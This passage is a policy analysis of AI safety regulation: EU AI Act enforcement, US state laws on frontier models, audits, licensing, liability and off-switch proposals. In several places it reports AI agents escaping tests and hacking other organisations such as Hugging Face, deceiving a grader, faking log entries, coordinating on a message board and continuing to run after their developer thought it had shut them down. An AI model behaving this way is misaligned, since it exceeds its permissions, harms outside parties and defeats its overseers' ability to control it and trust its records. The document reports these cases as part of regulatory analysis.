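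The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies whose models pose a systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must prove in another way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral all signed.

Wide support for the Code means that companies and officials share a description of what compliance involves, but it is weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The Code may have helped afterwards, since signatories commit to reporting incidents, but it evidently did not ensure that either company could contain its agents.

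Technical standards have done worse at keeping pace. For high-risk systems, the Act states duties in general terms, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and leaves European standards bodies to work out how to measure them. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding duty, but until that standard exists, the company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

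The standards were not ready in time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that in September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed a postponement and pressed for the standards to be finished. Two months later the Commission proposed a postponement. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the original proposal would have made the new dates depend on whether the standards were ready.

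The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set fixed dates instead. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the length of the delays.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
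| AI in certain products that already have safety rules, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it added bans, including the one on tools that make intimate images without consent. The first postponed rules will apply almost exactly five years after ChatGPT's launch. The postponed rules are the ones the Commission had in mind in 2021, so the oldest part of the Act will be the last to apply, although ChatGPT had done little to make it obsolete.

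The amendment also shows how fast the EU can legislate under a deadline. It took effect about eight months after it was proposed, which is quick for a law but longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up with closed ones. This delay makes the faster tools more important.

Using those tools requires staff, and Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The study recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission put other parts of the system in place just before its new powers began. It appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties they would advise on had begun (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted the procedure for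 testing companies' models, including how it gets access to them, on 20 July.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

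Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents on 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The first formal step was a round of information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates it to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because 29 August was a Saturday and his firm represents companies that provide models.

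One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The second set concerns a simpler duty, and the number of companies suggests that many had acted as if the rules did not apply during the year without fines.

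The Commission's language sharpened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work for a model on a company's own servers, much as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 did, but not for an open-weight model.

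On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control. Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

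The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission did not have a full overview and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which fits OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach in Australia.

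The AI Office also has a confidential channel for employees to report violations, which might help in such cases. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board in May, long before any regulator did.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet found a breach or imposed a fine.

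How quickly the Commission responded in law depends on what counts as a binding step. Its first requests for information came 39 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq's article, information requests are generally legally binding, but a company need not answer a simple one about a finished AI system. It is less clear whether that also holds for models. If a simple request does not count, the Commission may have taken no binding step on the attack in the 141 days to 4 December. OpenAI had blocked the test within four days of the disclosure.

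### A model that leaves the laboratory

To penalise anyone for the summer's incidents, the Commission must first show that the Act applies to them. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the law needs an update because of this exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and it is unclear how it applies when a laboratory test accidentally becomes a real-world one.

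Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. This reading is sensible policy, since the exemption exists to protect research that stays in the laboratory. It is less secure as law, because a company's duties would begin only when the model escapes, too late for the risk assessment that might have prevented it.

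Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks includes risks from developing a model. But the duty applies to providers of models on the market, and around 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

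The other 5% may give the Commission an easier case. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the White House had cleared for public release two days before the attack began. If OpenAI was selling that model in the EU by then, the exemption for unreleased models would not obviously cover it. OpenAI could reply that the agents ran in a test without the product's normal safeguards, and that the product its customers use was not at fault. A court may have to decide. The Italian case against OpenAI shows that an authority can lose on the question of its powers before anyone considers what the company did.

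### Too slow and too heavy

The compute threshold and the testing exemption are good evidence for critics who call the Act outdated. Virkkunen replies that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on its panel of experts and issue guidance as the technology changes. She is partly right. Legislators wrote the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk before any company had reported agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, yet the duties are broad enough to cover them. Their general wording has remained applicable better than the compute threshold has, for the same reason that negligence law could apply to chatbots from the start. But broad wording leaves more for the Commission to prove, and it had no power to do so until 2026.

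Other critics think the Act does too much. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their concern is that large American companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than the European start-ups trying to compete with them. If complying costs €500,000, a company with €10 million in revenue spends 5% of it, while a company with €10 billion spends 0.005%.

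This objection is fairly weak for general-purpose models, at least for now. The costliest duties apply to the few companies that can afford to train a very large model, and they cover any such model sold in the EU, wherever the company is based. The August requests went to Chinese companies as well. President Trump makes the opposite complaint, that Europe uses its technology laws to target American firms. The two best-known cases do involve American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies themselves disclosed the incidents that prompted the cases.

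The objection is stronger for high-risk systems, since an ordinary business that sells recruitment software has to comply too. Because the standards are late, it must also pay lawyers to interpret duties that the standards would have explained. The postponement gives such companies time, though those that prepared for August 2026 benefit less from having done so. It also leaves people outside the industry, such as job applicants rejected by faulty software, without these protections until December 2027.

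## Audits, pre-release testing and liability: laws and proposals beyond filtering

By early December 2026 the US Congress had passed no general law on the safety of the most capable AI models, so California, New York and Illinois had written their own. These state laws regulate the developer more than the output. A large developer must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, whether or not it uses filters. How much such a law adds depends on who checks the company's work, whether they check it before or after release, whether anyone can stop a release, and how the rule can change as models change.

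### A plan that the company writes

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later retraining towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires each of them to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

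A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. In the framework, the company describes how it will look for such risks, reduce them and use outside testers. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model by the time it releases the model.

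The law also covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so a law limited to released products would not have covered it.

The main weakness of SB 53 is that the company decides how cautious to be. It can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so promising less lowers its risk of a fine. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. SB 53 does not prevent such a change.

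A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the top group and much less for the largest. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

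OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so the attack would probably be reportable only under this exception. The agents tried to deceive a grader, and some faked entries in their records. But OpenAI could argue that the grader did not exist and that the deception did not make a catastrophe more likely. The break-in, by about 700 agents, might therefore not have been reportable under California law. A teenager's suicide is also outside the definition, which is why California needed a separate statute, SB 243, for companion chatbots.

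Another part of the definition, which is better drafted, excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, unless the other source is a general-purpose model. This puts the marginal-risk argument into law but keeps the baseline from rising with each release, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

SB 53 was a compromise. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Early proposals included a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the final bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon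 Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents. The bill went from introduction to binding law in less than a year, much faster than the EU's AI Act, but it contains far less.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the final version, which follows California's law closely and drops the audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

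New York's version is still stronger in a few ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Later violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. The act also creates an office, funded by the large developers, within the Department of Financial Services. The office can write detailed rules without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

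A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which mostly contains names, addresses, owners and contact details. This licence-like requirement can make a release unlawful because of a missing form or an unpaid fee, but not because of evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Illinois hires an auditor

Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that New York had dropped. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which makes Illinois the first state to require such audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their safety work to making them show that it operates as intended.

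The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the first audits in 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of leading models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Carahsoft, the penalties are the same as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

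The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including by following its own framework. If a framework promises that ten experts will spend 200 hours attacking each new model, an auditor can confirm that they did. But the developer may still pass even if 200 hours was far too little or the experts tested the wrong subjects.

An audit could be more useful on internal controls, which the auditor's report must assess in detail. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor might have asked who had the authority to stop a test after an alarm. Answering that question doesn't require a breakthrough in the science of testing, and clear authority to stop the test could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

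A yearly audit is slow for this industry. If a company releases models evenly through the year, the next audit comes six months after a release on average, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The auditor also cannot stop a release, although the attorney general can seek a penalty if the audit shows that the company ignored its framework.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

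Earlier drafts were more ambitious. One would have created a commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another might have protected developers from lawsuits over models that an approved body had certified, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. In the final version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm. Dropping the stronger protection was sensible, because it would have given developers an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. But dropping it also leaves them with less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

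A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits covered by the law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Illinois developers will need their first auditors a year before California's register has to open.

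| Law | Who checks | When | Power to stop a release | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, which reports to the state | By the day of release | None | Yearly advice to the legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, under a state office | By the day of release | Only over a missing disclosure or fee | The office can write rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer hires | Once a year from 2028 | Only over a missing disclosure or fee | Yearly advice to the legislature |
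| California SB 813 | A designated verifier, if the developer hires one | When the developer chooses | None | The agency revises its criteria |

### Tests that a company can decline

Governments can already test some models before release, when testing is most useful. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary pre-release testing in the United States. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which had checked the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, has a budget of about $10 million a year. Kornbluh compares this with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

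The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the FDA oversees thousands of products and there are only a few leading AI models. Still, $10 million does not pay for many specialists when companies compete fiercely to hire them. Kornbluh also objects that the testing is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is rigorous. When the government wanted Fable 5 off the market, it had to use an export rule that was poorly suited to the case.

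On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories already had safety frameworks, and the accord adds no penalty for weakening them.

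The UK AI Security Institute has a much better testing record, but it too depends on companies' consent. In September Mondaq reported that Anthropic had not submitted Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. OpenAI has suggested giving the institute a central role in new AI rules. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants it established in statute.

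Companies might be more open with voluntary testers than with an inspector who could fine them. OpenAI, for example, shared unreleased safeguards with the British testers. But a company can also decline the test it most expects to fail, or one that would delay an important launch. A law could require access for each major release and still leave room for closer cooperation. At the time of Mondaq's article, the British government had hinted at an AI bill but had not published a consultation.

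### Permission before release

Licensing would require developers to get a public body's approval before releasing a model, which they usually don't need now. Adam Hamilton, a senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to Kornbluh. She also describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy under which government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. The bill would therefore cover models that developers use widely themselves but never release, which a licence for public products would miss.

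The best argument against licensing is that the tests may be too weak to support the decision. Suppose the law allows a chatbot to give a certain kind of dangerous answer at most once in ten million conversations. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the regulator needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure, because a model that fails at rate *p* would pass that many only about 5% of the time. For a rate of one in ten million, that is about 30 million conversations. Software can run that many, but the result applies only to conversations like those in the test, so it gives no assurance against new kinds of attack.

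A licensing body could ask for other evidence, such as the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model and proof that the company can shut it down. It could also refuse obviously unprepared applicants, which would be worthwhile even if the licence could not certify that a model is safe. But the public might well treat the licence as proof of safety, and a company would certainly cite it in court.

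Cost is the other common objection. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that addresses this by sorting models into hazard levels, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to set the levels and the safeguards for each. A model that posed no serious danger would presumably face light requirements. The six-month deadline is ambitious, because Europe's standards bodies missed theirs on arguably easier subjects.

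### A new agency or an industry body

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new federal agency with wider powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They borrow the idea of "technical debt" from software, where hasty repairs make later changes slower and more expensive. They argue that regulators have built up a similar debt by applying old laws to new industries.

Ramzanali and Lenhart's main example is privacy. In 1973 an official committee proposed general principles for handling personal records, but the law Congress passed the following year covered only federal agencies. Congress then dealt with private industry one sector or scandal at a time. It protected video rental records in 1988, after a reporter obtained the rental history of a Supreme Court nominee. Ramzanali and Lenhart think AI policy is going the same way, with each new rule relying on an expert public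 body that does not exist.

Somebody in government probably has to understand these systems, whichever rules Congress chooses, but an agency to do this would be hard to create. The narrower Trahan–Obernolte bill on safety testing did not reach a vote in five months, and a bill that also covered competition and privacy would face more opposition. The agency also might not stay independent. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law.

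Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body instead, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay technical staff better than a government department could and revise its standards without legislation. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

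FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its work. AI does not yet have comparable laws or a comparable supervisor. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this support, and expects an AI version without a public supervisor to be weaker. An industry body could usefully write test methods, but it would need a statute and a public agency behind it before it could credibly block its members' products.

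### Who pays the evaluator

Much of the disagreement about these schemes concerns regulatory capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, for example when an evaluator needs the company's money, data or goodwill to do its job.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good example of how outside investigators can depend on AI companies, because METR took no fee and was unusually open about its limits. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reproduces a report that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few nonprofits could easily have paid that themselves. METR also had future invitations in mind when it drafted parts of its report, and an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

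The Illinois rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the company or charging a fee that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. California's AB 1405 forbids auditors from seeking a job with the company during an audit. An earlier draft would have given better protection by barring them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

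Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that each one keeps its safety commitments. These evaluators would have much more time than METR, which had six days at OpenAI. An evaluator working there in May might have heard about the agents' message board weeks before the attack. But people who share an office with a company's engineers for years may come to see problems as the engineers do. Unless a law protects the evaluators, the company can also limit their access or end the arrangement.

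A report commissioned by Governor Newsom contains a public version of the idea, in which state-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest developers. Probably the simplest protection against capture is to have the government assign the testers, as the Beyer–Jacobs–Maloy bill would. If a levy on developers paid for the testers, much as New York's levy pays for its new office, no company could choose a lenient tester or withhold the fee from a strict one. The government could still be captured, but elections and courts provide some check on public officials.

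Anthropic's draft legislation, which leaked in the autumn, would by contrast have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also made it so hard to block a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Ramzanali and Lenhart regard the episode as ordinary corporate lobbying that surprised only people who had expected better of Anthropic.

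### Making the developer pay

Liability avoids some of these problems because the government does not have to decide in advance which safeguards are good enough. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest effective safeguards. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove what a careful AI company would have done.

The weakness is that a company can lose only what it has. If a release has a probability *p* of causing harm *L*, and the company is worth *A*, its expected loss is

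*p* × min(*L*, *A*).

Suppose a company worth $20 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $200 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $200 million on prevention, although society would gain from spending up to $1 billion.

Compulsory insurance could close much of this gap. An insurer that covered the full $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion if it agreed with the estimate, and less if the developer could show that the model was safer. The insurer would then check the model before release, and a developer without cover could not launch. The law would not need a new standard each time the technology changed, because insurers could revise their prices.

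But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the 1%. They would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as a licensing agency. They might also refuse to cover the worst cases, since one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Liability with insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to a single disaster. Suicides and defective advice are closer to the first kind, although the families suing OpenAI still have to prove what caused each death.

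The state safety laws do little for such victims. New York and Illinois expressly give individuals no right to sue under them, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. The Beyer–Jacobs–Maloy bill would make developers liable for injuries that were reasonably foreseeable, with higher penalties for wilful violations. This standard is narrower than strict liability, because a company could argue that nobody had foreseen what its model would do.

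Kelly's framework would hold companies liable if they knowingly hid a serious risk. On its own, that rule could reward companies for not looking for risks. OpenAI found the Australian breaches by searching its old records at great expense, while a competitor that never searched would not know of any breaches to hide. The rule would work better alongside a duty to monitor.

### Deadlines with consequences

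Kornbluh's plan combines many of these measures, and its most original part aims to speed up regulation. Congress would give an expert agency specific duties and firm deadlines, and would write default rules that took effect automatically if the agency missed a deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste.

When the technical standards for high-risk AI were late, the EU postponed the duties that depended on them, which benefited companies that did not want to comply. Under Kornbluh's plan, a delay would instead bring the default rule into force, so an industry that disliked the default would have a reason to help the agency finish on time.

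Whether the plan works depends on how strict the default is. If it is more lenient than the rule the agency would probably write, companies gain by slowing the agency down. If it is very strict, it could remain in force for years after the science has changed, as the ban on cancer-causing food additives did. Congress could reduce that danger by making each default expire after a year or two unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

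Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, so that a captured or idle agency could not block enforcement by itself. Courts would then have to decide technical disputes with little expertise, and different courts might reach different answers. She would also require companies to know who their customers are, as banks do. That would help most with requests such as penetration testing, whose legitimacy depends on who is asking.

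Writing on 30 November 2026, a few weeks after the midterm elections, she describes several other proposals. A proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the largest developers to maintain a working off switch for their most powerful models. Under the proposals in Newsom's expert report, companies would have to prove that their off switch works, and the state could order a dangerous model to be shut down. The off-switch requirement may be the easiest of the proposed rules to test. In July, OpenAI thought it had stopped a family of models, then found another version running four days later. A drill could have revealed the problem beforehand. An off switch would not stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

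Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A ban would not require precise measurements of risk, but the law would have to define how much help from AI is too much, because developers already use models to help build the next ones. None of these proposals had become law by the end of November.

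### Race, moats and override

The Trump administration opposes most new rules. It regards AI as a race with China, and Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax. In China, he said the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. In late November, he threatened to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make "Super Intelligence" the mandatory name for AI.

The argument about China has some force against a slow licensing system, which could delay every American release, but little against the state laws, which mostly require documents and reports that careful companies already produce. China also regulates its own developers, although its rules mainly cover content and do little to limit a model's ability to hack.

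Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that asked for exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", where established companies use rules to keep new ones out. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

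Ferguson is right to be suspicious of that request. An agreement among the largest companies to slow down could protect customers from a dangerous race, but it could also shield the companies from competition. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting any exemption to specific safety measures and letting a public body supervise the talks. A legal limit on the pace of development would make a private agreement unnecessary.

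His warning applies less to the state laws, which exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most of the duties. These companies must still report incidents and publish basic information if they train a model above the computing threshold, but very few small companies could afford to train one. However, the threshold is high enough to miss some capable models. Kimi K2.5, the capable Chinese open model that falls below the EU's threshold, used an estimated one seventeenth of the computing needed to reach the American one.

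Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, argues that three substantially similar laws on leading models amount to a national standard in practice. The remaining differences seem manageable. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, for instance, will also meet California's usual 15-day limit.

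The president's main response to state AI laws was to issue an executive order against them in December 2025. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days, the National Law Review noted. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law, but overriding that law normally takes an act of Congress. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The Beyer–Jacobs–Maloy bill would instead set a federal minimum and let states go further.

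A single national law would be simpler for companies and would protect people in the other 47 states. But if Congress overrides the state laws first and leaves the standards to an agency, the country could go years without a binding rule. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal standards apply.

Some state laws already allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York may accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict as their own reporting duties. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.
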